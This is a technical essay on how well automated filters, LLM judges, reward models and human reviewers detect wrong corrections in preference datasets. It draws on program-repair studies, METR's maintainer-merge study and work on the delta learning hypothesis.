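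How a classifier represents code seems to make only a small difference to its accuracy. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation*, trained more than 500 models on hand-designed features, token sequences, syntax trees, and graphs of how control and data flow through the program. The best model for each type of representation had an accuracy between 80.4% and 83.7%.

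A prompted language model can also judge patches. In the ComPass experiments, GPT-3.5 was right only 62% of the time, possibly because the prompt named the output "is_overfitting" but defined 0 as the answer for a patch that *is* overfitting. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a judge model did better on patches for 79 Linux kernel bugs, agreeing about 90% of the time with people who had compared the patches with the developers' fixes.

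Judging a patch is easier with a good fix to compare it against. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), one model, the adjudicator, sees the maintainers' patch and test changes, but the judges under study never do. People building preference data without reference answers have to rely on judges that also work without them.

### Why a balanced test set flatters a filter

The ComPass test set contains 1,169 correct patches and 1,105 overfitting ones, a far more even balance than repair tools produce. The researchers added 965 fixes written by developers, without which the set would have only 204 correct patches.

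ComPass's reported scores imply that it accepted about 88% of the correct patches and 11% of the overfitting ones. The table shows what would happen if those rates held on two less balanced sets from the studies discussed below.

| Source of the patches | Correct : overfitting | Correct share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|
| ComPass test set | 1,169 : 1,105 | 89% |
| Ten older repair tools | 129 : 690 | 59% |
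| PraPR, a tool that searches exhaustively | 83 : 1,905 | 25% |

The last two figures are calculations, not test results, and they are probably optimistic. Most of the correct patches in the ComPass set came from developers and all the overfitting ones came from tools, so a classifier could do well partly by learning to recognise developers' code. A filter trained on good answers written by people and bad answers written by models would have the same problem.

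An unbalanced set can also make a filter look better than it is on a different measure. Of the PraPR patches rejected by S3, one of the similarity-based filters, 95.9% were overfitting, but so were 95.8% of all the PraPR patches. Rejecting patches at random would have given about the same precision. A builder should instead measure the filter's false-acceptance rate, and the share of correct items it accepts, on ordinary output from the reviser.

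### Six filters on realistic patches

*Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) tested six filters on two sets of patches for Java bugs, with correct and overfitting patches in roughly the proportions that repair tools produce. Within each set, every tool had the same computing environment and time budget. The first set contains 129 correct and 690 overfitting patches from ten older tools, which had up to eight hours per bug. The second contains 63 correct and 107 overfitting patches from RepairLLaMA, a language model fine-tuned for repair.

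Two of the filters were static, two ran the program, and two were learned. One of the static filters, MIPI, crashed on 425 of the 819 patches in the first set, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison, which used only patches that the other five could all process. The table shows the most lenient filter, Invalidator, and the strictest, LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model to classify patches.

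| Filter and patches | Correct before filtering | Correct patches kept | Overfitting patches removed | Correct after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidator, older tools | 16% | 92% | 35% | 21% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect, older tools | 16% | 45% | 87% | 40% |
| Invalidator, RepairLLaMA | 37% | 89% | 12% | 38% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect, RepairLLaMA | 37% | 37% | 77% | 49% |

Invalidator barely distinguished the language model's correct patches from its overfitting ones, accepting 89% of the former and 88% of the latter. In their own test, Le-Cong and colleagues reported that it caught 79% of overfitting patches. The comparison may not be exact, because Williams and colleagues excluded filters that need the developer's fix but included Invalidator, whose original design needs it.

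LLM4PatchCorrect did better, but 60% of the patches it accepted from the older tools were still wrong. It had the highest accuracy on that set, at 80%, but a filter that rejected every patch would have been 84% accurate.

Of the other three filters, the naturalness filter barely changed the share of correct patches in either set. A classifier by Tian and colleagues removed 71% of the older tools' overfitting patches but also 73% of their correct ones. FixCheck, which runs the program, was better at keeping correct patches than at removing wrong ones.

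Losing correct patches is a bigger problem for a developer than for a dataset builder. LLM4PatchCorrect rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs that had at least one, which would leave a developer with no fix for those bugs. A dataset builder can drop some prompts and still have a large dataset, although the remaining prompts may be those whose corrections are easiest to recognise.

Williams and colleagues suggest combining the filters that run programs with the learned ones, but their results give some reason to doubt that a simple combination would help much. Nearly every correct patch that a learned filter accepted was also accepted by one of the filters that run programs, and the learned filters rejected most of the overfitting patches that those filters rejected. Requiring both kinds to accept a patch would therefore give much the same result as using the learned filters alone.

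### Comparing a filter with random selection

A filter that saves work should help someone find a correct patch sooner than picking patches at random. Petke, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair*, proposed this comparison. If a bug has $N$ patches, of which $K$ are correct, and a developer inspects $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one correct patch is

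$$
P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} .
$$

The fraction is the chance that every inspected patch is wrong. Suppose two of six patches are correct and the developer inspects two. There are 15 possible pairs, and 6 of them contain only wrong patches, so the chance of finding a correct patch is 1 − 6/15, or 60%. It rises to 80% after three inspections and 93% after four.

There are often few patches to inspect. In Petke and colleagues' experiment, a tool that could patch a bug produced a median of two distinct patches for it, so reading them all might take less time than setting up a filter.

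Williams and colleagues calculated how many random inspections give a 95% chance of finding a correct patch, then compared this with the number needed after filtering. Random selection matched or beat the filters on most bugs, from 71% against the naturalness filter to 96% against FixCheck. The figure was 76% against LLM4PatchCorrect and 82% against Invalidator.

These percentages somewhat understate how well the filters work. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so no filter could beat a random choice. Without those bugs, the percentages range from 55% to 93%.

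The scoring also assumes that a developer reads every wrong patch the filter accepted before reaching a correct one. One bug in a charting library had 8 correct patches and 21 overfitting ones. A filter that accepted all 29 would score 22 inspections, which was also Invalidator's score. Random selection from the same patches scores 8.

Williams and colleagues also evaluated the filters with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for random guessing and high only if a filter identifies both correct and overfitting patches. On the RepairLLaMA patches, no filter scored significantly above zero.

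A builder who samples several corrections per prompt can run a simpler version of the test by grading every correction for a sample of prompts and checking whether the filter's first choice is right more often than a random one. If two of six corrections are right, a random choice is right a third of the time.

### Filters on new kinds of patch

Most of the repair tools used to build earlier test sets stopped at the first patch that passed. Yang and colleagues used PraPR, which edits compiled Java code quickly enough to try every change it supports. PraPR produced 1,988 patches that passed the tests, of which 83 were correct and 1,905 were overfitting.

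On an earlier set of patches, 84% of those that ODS accepted were correct. On the PraPR patches for the older version of the same benchmark, only 6% were. Part of the fall came from correct patches being much rarer in the new set. If ODS had accepted the same proportions of correct and overfitting patches as before, about 34% of the accepted patches would have been correct. The rest of the fall came from ODS being less accurate on the new set. It accepted 18% of the overfitting patches, up from 5%, and 30% of the correct ones, down from 73%.

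PraPR often replaces a variable, constant or method with another of the same type, and most of ODS's 202 features don't capture such a change. For one bug, PraPR produced 103 passing patches. ODS accepted 23 of them, but only two were correct. Of the 23, 11 only replaced one method call with another. ODS also rejected more than 40% of the developers' fixes, which tend to be more complicated than PraPR's edits.

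The similarity-based filters failed for a related reason. Among the earlier patches, correct ones were more similar to the original code than overfitting ones, but this difference disappeared in the PraPR patches on two of the three measures. Filters that ran tests were generally more stable but still missed most of the overfitting patches.

Naturalness was the most promising static method on PraPR's patches, where it ranked correct patches higher than the similarity measures did. But when Williams and colleagues used naturalness to filter RepairLLaMA's patches, the filter accepted 77% of the overfitting ones. They suggest that language models write natural-looking code whether or not it is correct. For the same reason, fluency is probably a poor guide to whether a language model's correction is right.

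Small edits may cause similar problems in text. A CLAIR revision can change a single number in a long answer, and a filter that responds mostly to tone, length and structure may score both versions nearly the same. A builder therefore needs to remeasure the filter's error rates after changing the reviser or its instructions, even if the prompts stay the same.

### Reward models and preference labels

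Builders can also filter preference data with a reward model. The one in *When Data is the Algorithm*, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four popular datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer). Agreement was higher on Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to spot. A second reward model gave broadly similar results.

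When the reward model disagrees with a label, either could be wrong. Suppose that a share $e$ of the labels are wrong, that the reward model ranks a share $r$ of the pairs wrongly, and that these errors are independent. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements is

$$
d = e(1-r) + r(1-e), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{d-r}{1-2r} .
$$

If the labels and the reward model disagree on 25% of pairs and the reward model is wrong on 5%, about 22% of the labels are wrong. If the reward model is wrong on 15%, about 14% of the labels are wrong. If it is wrong on 25%, the labels could all be right. A builder can't tell which of these is true without checking some of the pairs another way.

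Dropping every pair on which the reward model and the original judge disagree may still improve the dataset. In the middle case, out of 1,000 pairs, this would remove about 121 wrong labels and 129 right ones, and only about 3% of the remaining labels would be wrong. That result assumes independent errors. If both models favour long answers, they will agree on many wrong labels, and the filter will keep those pairs.

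For some pairs, the reward model and the label can disagree without either being wrong. The two responses may be nearly identical, or the label may reflect different criteria from those the reward model learned. HelpSteer, for example, averages several scores to determine which response is better.

Even a perfect reward model would only confirm the ranking, so a builder who wants correct responses has to check the chosen response separately.

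### Judges on errors by capable models

People building preference data may use the same model to write corrections and to judge them. As a follow-up to a training experiment, Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) tested how well two frontier models recognise their own mistakes. The models wrote programs for short Python tasks, each with about three ordinary tests and a hundred extra ones. A program that passed the ordinary tests but failed the extra ones counted as falsely accepted.

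The models then read programs without running them and scored how likely each was to be correct. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen falsely accepted one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Judge | On a small model's errors | On its own errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.894 | 0.617 |
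| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.786 | 0.639 |

This difference has a large effect on filtering. Suppose a judge's scores for correct and incorrect programs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold lets only 10% of incorrect programs pass. About 69% of correct programs would pass with an AUC of 0.894, compared with only about 19% with an AUC of 0.617.

The two columns involve different programs, so the drop doesn't show that models are especially bad at detecting their own mistakes. Zhang therefore had each judge score the other's programs too. All four combinations gave an AUC between 0.59 and 0.64, and neither model judged its own programs clearly worse than the other model did. The results don't rule out a small disadvantage in judging one's own work, but the main problem seems to be that these programs were hard for both judges. Zhang also cites Zhou and colleagues, who showed that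 stronger models' errors are harder for other models to detect.

Even the low scores may overstate how well the judges recognised wrong programs. About 80% of the falsely accepted programs had no correct program for the same task to compare with, so a judge could score above chance by recognising which tasks had weak tests. On the other hand, Zhang found that some of the extra tests were wrong. If correct programs from the frontier models were counted as errors as a result, the judges' scores would be unfairly low.

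Zhang's experiment tested only two judges on one type of task, but it is still a good reason not to validate a judge on a weak model's mistakes and then use it to filter a strong model's corrections.

### Judges from the reviser's family

Bias may remain even when the judge and the model that generated the training data are different models from the same company. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The average bias score was 23.6% when the same model generated the data and did the judging, 8.9% when the two models were from the same series, and 2.8% when they were from the same family but different series.

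These scores come from comparisons between trained models, not from checks of individual corrections, so they don't measure how many more wrong corrections a related judge would accept. In the earlier experiment on verified revisions, judges showed no clear preference for corrections to their own drafts. But a judge's preference for a familiar style could matter more for open-ended text, where no objective check is available. A judge from another family, or at least another series, is therefore a safer choice.

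How the builder presents the correction to the judge may also matter. Zhang cites a study by Khullar and colleagues in which models judged actions more leniently when the structure of the conversation implied that the actions were their own, but not when they were simply told so. A builder can avoid this by showing the judge each correction in a new conversation instead of asking for a verdict straight after the revision.

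A judge from another model family can still share the reviser's mistakes. In Zhang's training experiment, small models from three unrelated families gave the same wrong outputs on a minority of the tasks they all failed, even before training began. Measuring how often this happens with corrections requires human labels on a sample, and a judge can replace only some of those labels. Zhang cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of true labels an evaluation needs by more than half, whatever statistical correction is applied.

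## Having people judge whether a correction is right

Measuring a filter's error rates requires human labels, which are sometimes wrong too. Several studies show how often reviewers disagree and when they overlook errors.

### Developers comparing patches with a known fix

In *On reliability of patch correctness assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2019) recruited 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches from eight repair tools, including GenProg, Kali, Nopol and Angelix. The researchers who built some of these tools had already labelled the patches, including those from their own tools, so their labels could have been biased.

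The developers had 3.5 years of experience on average. They worked in seven groups of five, and everyone in a group independently judged the same 27 patches in at most an hour, which allowed a little over two minutes per patch. A web page showed each patch beside the fix written by the project's own developers, with links to the source code and the failing test. Participants answered "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" to whether the two were "semantically equivalent".

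| | Incorrect | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five gave the same verdict | 95 | 23 | 118 (62%) |
| All agreed, ignoring "I don't know" | 132 | 23 | 155 (82%) |
| A majority agreed | 152 | 35 | 187 (99%) |

Of the 71 patches without a unanimous verdict, 37 lacked one only because someone answered "I don't know". For the other 34, at least one developer called the patch correct and another called it incorrect, even though they could all see the right fix.

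In one case, reviewers had to compare two conditions in a stopwatch program. The developer's fix updated the stop time only if the watch was running, while the machine's patch updated it only if no stop time had been recorded. The two conditions are equivalent only if a running watch never has a recorded stop time, and checking that means reading the rest of the program. The researchers behind the tool had labelled the patch correct, but the independent developers labelled it incorrect.

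The majority verdict matched the researchers' labels on 166 of 187 patches (89%). This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because most of the patches were incorrect and calling every patch incorrect would have matched the majority on 81%. The majority rejected 10 of the 43 patches that the researchers had labelled correct (23%), but accepted only 2 of the 135 that they had labelled incorrect. The researchers may have been too lenient, or the developers may have missed some unusual but valid repairs. Dataset builders therefore most need a second opinion on corrections that have been labelled correct.

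Le, Bao and colleagues also generated tests from the developers' fixes, using DiffTGen and a general-purpose test generator called Randoop. DiffTGen exposed 27 of the patches as incorrect, and Randoop exposed 31. Together they caught 51, about a third of the 152 that the majority had called incorrect, and they rejected no others. The tool researchers had labelled one of the 51 correct and three "unknown", so tests that miss most incorrect patches can still settle some cases that people find hard.

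Some disagreements were simple mistakes. The study team emailed 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority and asked them to look at the patch again, without telling them they were in the minority. Eight replied, and five switched to the majority's answer. Of the three who kept their answers, one was unsure about a complex expression, another objected to a small difference that others might ignore, and the third thought the two patches had the same intention.

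The developers had never worked on these projects. Wu and colleagues point out that agreement among outsiders doesn't show what a project's unwritten requirements were. Someone who reviews a correction to a stranger's prompt is in a similar position and usually has no reference answer either.

### Accuracy without a reference

Liu and colleagues built the benchmark CodePrefBench to test judges of code. Its annotators were 18 software developers, 95% of whom had more than two years of programming experience. For each pair of programs, three developers saw the task and both programs, but no reference, and chose the better program by a stated criterion. The majority vote counted as the human answer.

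The researchers already knew which program was better. They had used tests to judge correctness, counts of processor instructions to judge efficiency, and a static analyser, which looks for known kinds of vulnerability, to judge security. The developers' answers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security, so the paper describes 15.1% to 40.3% of the tasks as unsolved.

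Those scores combine wrong answers with ties, because a pair that the developers judged equal earned half a point. The last two columns of the table separate the two, using the uncertainty ranges the paper gives beside each score.

| Criterion | Score | Judged equal | Right when they picked one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

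The security score is low mainly because the developers called nearly three-quarters of the pairs equally secure. They seldom noticed a vulnerability, but they were usually right when they did see a difference. For efficiency, they chose one of the pair as better far more often and were wrong more often.

The developers' stated confidence didn't reflect this. They always rated it "high" or "very high" on all three criteria. They chose "very high" more often for security (19.2%) than for efficiency (11.3%), although the security score was 15 points lower. A builder therefore can't find doubtful labels by asking reviewers how confident they are.

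Each judgment took 7.8 minutes on average, so the three judgments for each pair took 23.4 minutes. Liu and colleagues estimated the cost at about $6.10 per pair, based on California's minimum wage, but experienced developers would normally charge much more.

For another part of the benchmark, the researchers asked the developers which of two programs they would use, a question with no objective answer. They drew on 309 programming tasks and kept 145 pairs, after dropping ties and pairs on which the three annotators gave conflicting answers. A dataset that keeps only the pairs people agree on leaves out many cases where the choice is a matter of taste, and such cases are probably more common in open-ended text than in code.

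### Whether maintainers would merge a patch

A project's own maintainers know its requirements better than outside reviewers do. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest.

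The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or requested further changes and gave a main reason. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, although real projects often require tests. It also mixed in 47 patches that people had written for the same projects, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

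The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. Some rejections may reflect stricter standards today or differences between maintainers. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks that normally run on a pull request. Still, they rated about 85% of the human-written patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

If maintainers turn away about a third of patches that the projects really did accept, then a raw count of rejected AI patches makes the AI look worse than it is. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by the human one:

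$$
\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{share of AI patches merged}}{\text{share of human patches merged}} .
$$

The automated score needs no such adjustment because every human patch passes the tests. If a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge its patch on 25%, the raw gap is 35 percentage points. Dividing 25% by 0.68 gives 37%, which reduces the gap to 23 points. In the study, the average gap was 34.9 points before adjustment and 24.2 after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

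Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers reject acceptable AI patches as often as they rejected these human ones. It also treats 68% as exact, although a sample of 47 is consistent with a true rate from about 54% to 80%. In the invented example, the adjusted gap could therefore range from 14 to 29 points. METR notes that its error bars omit this uncertainty.

The adjusted gap also differed between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so it's impossible to tell whether the unusually high standards are the project's or that maintainer's.

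METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and they would have merged a failing patch for only one task. The 31 patches were not a random sample, so this is only a rough check, but correcting for it hardly changed the results.

### Why "would not merge" is not "incorrect"

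The maintainers' reasons for rejection fell into three main categories:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch causes a fault somewhere else.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

Only the first two categories mean that the program misbehaves, while a patch in the third may be correct on every input. The mix of reasons also changed from model to model. More of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests than its predecessor's, but maintainers also found more functional faults among those that passed. Claude 4 Opus had more patches whose only problem was code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality.

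The finding that maintainers would reject half of the passing patches is therefore compatible with the PatchDiff study's estimate that about 11% were incorrect. The two studies also tested different agents. An accepted patch isn't necessarily correct either, since the maintainers couldn't run the tests and had been told that the patches had passed some.

The models had one attempt, whereas people who write patches usually get feedback and try again, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. But corrections in preference datasets also often get only one attempt. The newest model in the study came out in 2025, so later models may do better.

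Asking reviewers "would you be happy to send this reply?" about a correction is the closest equivalent to asking "would you merge this?" about a patch. A reviewer may say no because a number is wrong, the reviser spoiled a good paragraph, or the tone is stiff. A dataset builder who records only the "no", without the reason, can't use it to estimate how many corrections are wrong.

### How a suggested fix affects the reviewer

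The correction itself may influence the person judging it. *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (Tao, Kim and colleagues, 2014) gives some indirect evidence. In its experiment, 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers tried to fix up to five real bugs in two Java projects. For each bug, a participant received either the name of the faulty method, a good machine-made patch or a bad one.

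Both patches for each bug passed all the tests. "Good" and "bad" refer to how acceptable 85 developers and students had found the patches in an earlier survey, so a "good" patch was only the better of the two. The instructions warned that the suggested patch might not fix the bug.

| Aid | Submitted fixes | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 109 | 48% |
| Good patch | 116 | 71% |
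| Bad patch | 112 | 33% |

Adjusted for the bug and the participant's experience, the odds of a correct fix were 3.5 times as high with a good patch. The harm from a bad patch was less certain (p = 0.09), so the drop from 48% to 33% could be partly due to chance. Neither kind of patch made much difference to how long people spent.

The effect varied a lot between bugs. On the hardest one, 70% of the fixes from people with the good patch were correct, while nobody in the other two groups fixed it. On the easiest, people who were told only which method was faulty did better than both groups with patches. For another bug, the bad patch emptied the loop where the error occurred, and people who saw it did no worse than those told only the method's name. Tao, Kim and colleagues suggest that such a crude repair made people suspicious. A fluent wrong correction would give a reviewer less reason to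 be suspicious.

Having a correct patch among the suggestions doesn't always help. Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, gave one group of developers five patches for a faulty line of C code, only one of which was correct, and told another group only which line was faulty. The group with the patches did not produce more correct fixes. Similarly, a reviewer asked to choose the best of several corrections may not recognize the right one.

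The participants in both experiments were repairing code, and reviewers who only judge corrections may react differently. Still, having reviewers write down what a good answer needs before they see any attempt takes little effort.

### Preferred answers that are wrong

The studies described so far concern code. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) checked answers in HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two replies from a language model. They used GPT-4o to pick out the mathematical questions, sampled 50 at random, and had three annotators mark whether the chosen reply was accurate. More than 40% of the chosen replies were wrong.

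With 50 items, sampling error alone is about 14 percentage points in either direction. The figure also covers only questions that GPT-4o classed as mathematical, with replies from models that were weak at arithmetic. It can't be used as an error rate for the whole dataset, most of which isn't about maths. The paper doesn't report how often its three annotators agreed, though this matters less for simple arithmetic than it would for advice.

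The paper's examples are at least as useful as the percentage. In one pair, the user asks for the square root of 9. The chosen reply gives 3.16 and the rejected one gives 3, so the label is backwards. Another pair concerns the equation 23*z* + 3 = 10, whose solution is about 0.30. The chosen reply gives 0.7 and the rejected one gives 2.6, so both are wrong, but the chosen one is closer. In a third pair, the user asks for 27 + 10, and neither conversation gives the sum.

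The people who labelled HH-RLHF were asked to choose the better of two replies, so they could do the job properly and still choose a wrong answer. The 40% is therefore the share of chosen answers that are wrong, not the share of labels that are wrong. So even a dataset labelled entirely by people can contain many incorrect chosen responses.

People may not even point out that both options are wrong. Góral and colleagues gave 50 people a quiz of 30 additions, each with two suggested answers and a text box for the reply. People averaged 26.5 right on the 27 ordinary questions. On the other three, they noticed that both suggestions were wrong only two times in three on average. The paper's more detailed counts don't add up to that average, so the exact rate is doubtful. But the participants could clearly do the sums, and many still picked one of the two numbers offered.

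### A review procedure for corrections

These studies suggest a procedure that a builder could use on a random sample of corrections. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on preference data, so the evidence for it is evidence for its parts. Each reviewer works alone and does the following for each item:

1. Read the prompt and any source material, and note what a good answer must contain.
2. Read the original response and the correction, in random order and without being told which is which. Mark each one "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain".
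3. For every "incorrect", give a counterexample.
4. Say which response is better, or choose "about equal" or "uncertain".

Steps 2 and 4 ask separate questions because the answers can differ, as they do in these pairs:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Is the chosen one correct? | Is it better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `best = numbers[0]` | `best = 0` | Yes | Yes |
| `best = -1` | `best = 0` | No | Yes |
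| Return the last number | `best = 0` | No | No |
| √9 = 3.16 | √9 = 3 | No | No |
| *z* = 0.7 | *z* = 2.6 | No | Arguably |

Marking both responses as correct or incorrect also shows which of the four transitions occurred. A reviewer who only compared the two might correctly prefer the original without noticing that the reviser had made a correct answer incorrect.

People judging prose need a definition of "correct". For the Paris question, the instructions could require that every statement about the restaurants agree with the table and that the reply judge how relevant the example is. Complaints about style go in a separate field, as code quality did in the maintainers' study. They can affect which response is better, but not whether a response is correct.

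If a reviewer supports an objection with a counterexample, another reviewer can check the objection instead of just outvoting it. For code, a counterexample is an input and its correct output, such as `[-7, -4]` and −4. For the stopwatch patch, it would be a series of button presses that leaves the watch running with a stop time already recorded. For text, the reviewer quotes the faulty passage and names the fact, source or requirement it conflicts with. In the RGT experiment, counterexamples exposed mistakes in earlier researchers' labels.

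A drawback of this rule is that tired reviewers will drift towards "correct" if it takes only a click and "incorrect" takes work. Requiring a short note of what they checked makes the effort more even. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) similarly required annotators of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of more than 40,000 preference samples, to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words.

A reviewer who suspects an error but can't show one should answer "uncertain" and give the reason. If the prompt is ambiguous, more reviewers won't help. If the topic needs a specialist, one specialist may help more than five generalists, as the security results suggest. "Uncertain" can be the largest category, as it was in the PatchDiff study's manual inspection of patches. Forcing those cases into "correct" or "incorrect" would have given a simpler but much less meaningful result.

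Wang, Zeng and colleagues gave annotators the option "Neither response is valid", which addresses the problem in the quiz. They then removed every sample for which anyone had chosen it, along with outlying annotations and samples with large disagreements. This is a sensible way to clean training data, but they calculated their agreement score, a weighted kappa of 0.89 where 1 is perfect, after the removal, so it overstates how well people agreed on the original samples. A builder estimating an error rate has to keep the uncertain and disputed items in the count.

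**Number of reviewers.** If each reviewer is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 94% of the time and a majority of five 97%. A majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that the reviewers share. For example, three generalists who all overlook the same vulnerability will agree on the wrong verdict.

Reviewers should submit their verdicts before they discuss them, and the builder should keep both the first and final verdicts. The initial rate of agreement indicates how hard the task is, and the later increase indicates how much of the disagreement was confusion. Tao, Kim and colleagues used much the same process when three people graded 337 submitted fixes. The graders at first agreed on 283 (84%), even with a written description of each right answer. After they had cleared up some misunderstandings and graded again separately, they agreed on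 326 (97%), and a majority vote decided the remaining 11.

The builder also mixes in some corrections already known to be right or wrong, without marking them. The right ones show how often reviewers reject acceptable corrections, just as the human-written patches showed how often the maintainers rejected acceptable patches. The wrong ones are needed to detect a reviewer who accepts everything, since that reviewer would score perfectly on the right ones.

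The known-bad items should contain the kinds of errors the reviser makes. Corrections that failed a held-out check are a good source, as long as someone has confirmed the failure. An absurd number inserted into an answer is too easy a test, because reviewers who catch it may still miss a plausible invented detail. The known-good items need checking too, since a response can be wrong even if a person wrote it or a project merged it.

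A handful of items with known answers can reveal a careless reviewer, but it is too few to measure an error rate. If reviewers accept all of 20 known-good items, their true rate of false rejection could still be as high as 14%. With 50 items, the upper limit falls to about 6%. A builder also needs these error rates to adjust the final estimate statistically.

At 7.8 minutes per judgment, three reviews each of 200 corrections and 40 known items would take about 94 hours. Assigning two reviewers first and adding a third only when they disagree would save time without changing the final verdicts, because the third can't change the majority when the first two agree. If reviewers are independent and right 85% of the time, about a quarter of the items would need a third review, and the total would fall to about 70 hours. The saving will be smaller on difficult prose, where reviewers will disagree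 or answer "uncertain" more often.

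## Deciding whether to keep a correction that is better but still wrong

Reviewers who check a correction dataset carefully will find pairs like the one that prefers `best = -1` to `best = 0` in the largest-integer function. The label is accurate, but both functions are wrong, so the reviewers have to decide whether the pair is worth training on.

### Learning from answers weaker than the model's own

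In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) make the best case for keeping such pairs. They propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality, or delta, between two responses even when both are worse than its own. To test this, they removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Fine-tuning it to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it with DPO on the preference pairs instead raised the average to 64.5.

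A gain of 0.6 points is small, but imitating the same chosen responses lowered the model's score by 7.8 points. It also mattered which response was labeled as chosen. When the 8B model's own answers were chosen and the 3B model's were rejected, DPO raised the average to 64.3. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 63.2.

The gains were larger in a full training recipe. Tülu 3 is an openly documented model whose preference data came from many strong models, and GPT-4o judged the responses at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept its prompts and its starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but had one small model write every chosen response, had a smaller one write every rejected response, and used no judge. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks.

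| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

The pairs from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen models matched the original data, although GPT-4o disagreed with about a fifth of their labels. The 1.5B model's responses helped less, probably because it was much weaker than the model being trained.

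Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models to separate the effect of the delta's size from that of the chosen response's quality. Results improved as the delta grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. They also stopped improving much once the chosen responses came from a model about as good as the one in training. Two datasets made the model worse despite their excellent chosen responses, which came from the 72B model and were paired with rejected responses from the 32B or 14B model. Geng and colleagues suspect that both responses in these pairs were so much better than the model's own that lowering their probabilities suppressed good behaviour.

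They also prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Training moves the student towards the better of two teachers and away from the worse one, so mistakes that the teachers share cancel out. In their example, the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 input dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of such teachers improve the student. But if the better teacher shares more of the student's mistakes than the worse one does, training reinforces those mistakes. Corrections largely avoid this problem, at least in the simplified model, because the rejected response usually comes from the student itself.

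### Evidence that the chosen response has to be good

Pan and colleagues reach the less encouraging conclusion that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines the result. One of their proofs covers a setup close to correction data, in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model in training keeps generating new rejected ones. If β is small, DPO in this setup is almost equivalent to fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others, and when the rejected responses are random samples from the model, these effects roughly cancel, leaving the push towards the chosen responses.

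A correction dataset starts out much like this because the model being trained wrote the originals. It becomes less similar as the model changes and the originals stop being typical of what it would write. But at least early in training, a wrong correction may act much like an example to imitate, which would be harmful if the model usually does better on the same prompt.

Pan and colleagues also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into "best", "high", "medium", "low" and "worst", then trained on different combinations of these. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate for UltraFeedback prompts. It also gives averages, calculated from the paper's scores on five benchmarks, for both UltraFeedback and a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant 2.

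| Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval, UltraFeedback | Average, UltraFeedback | Average, Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
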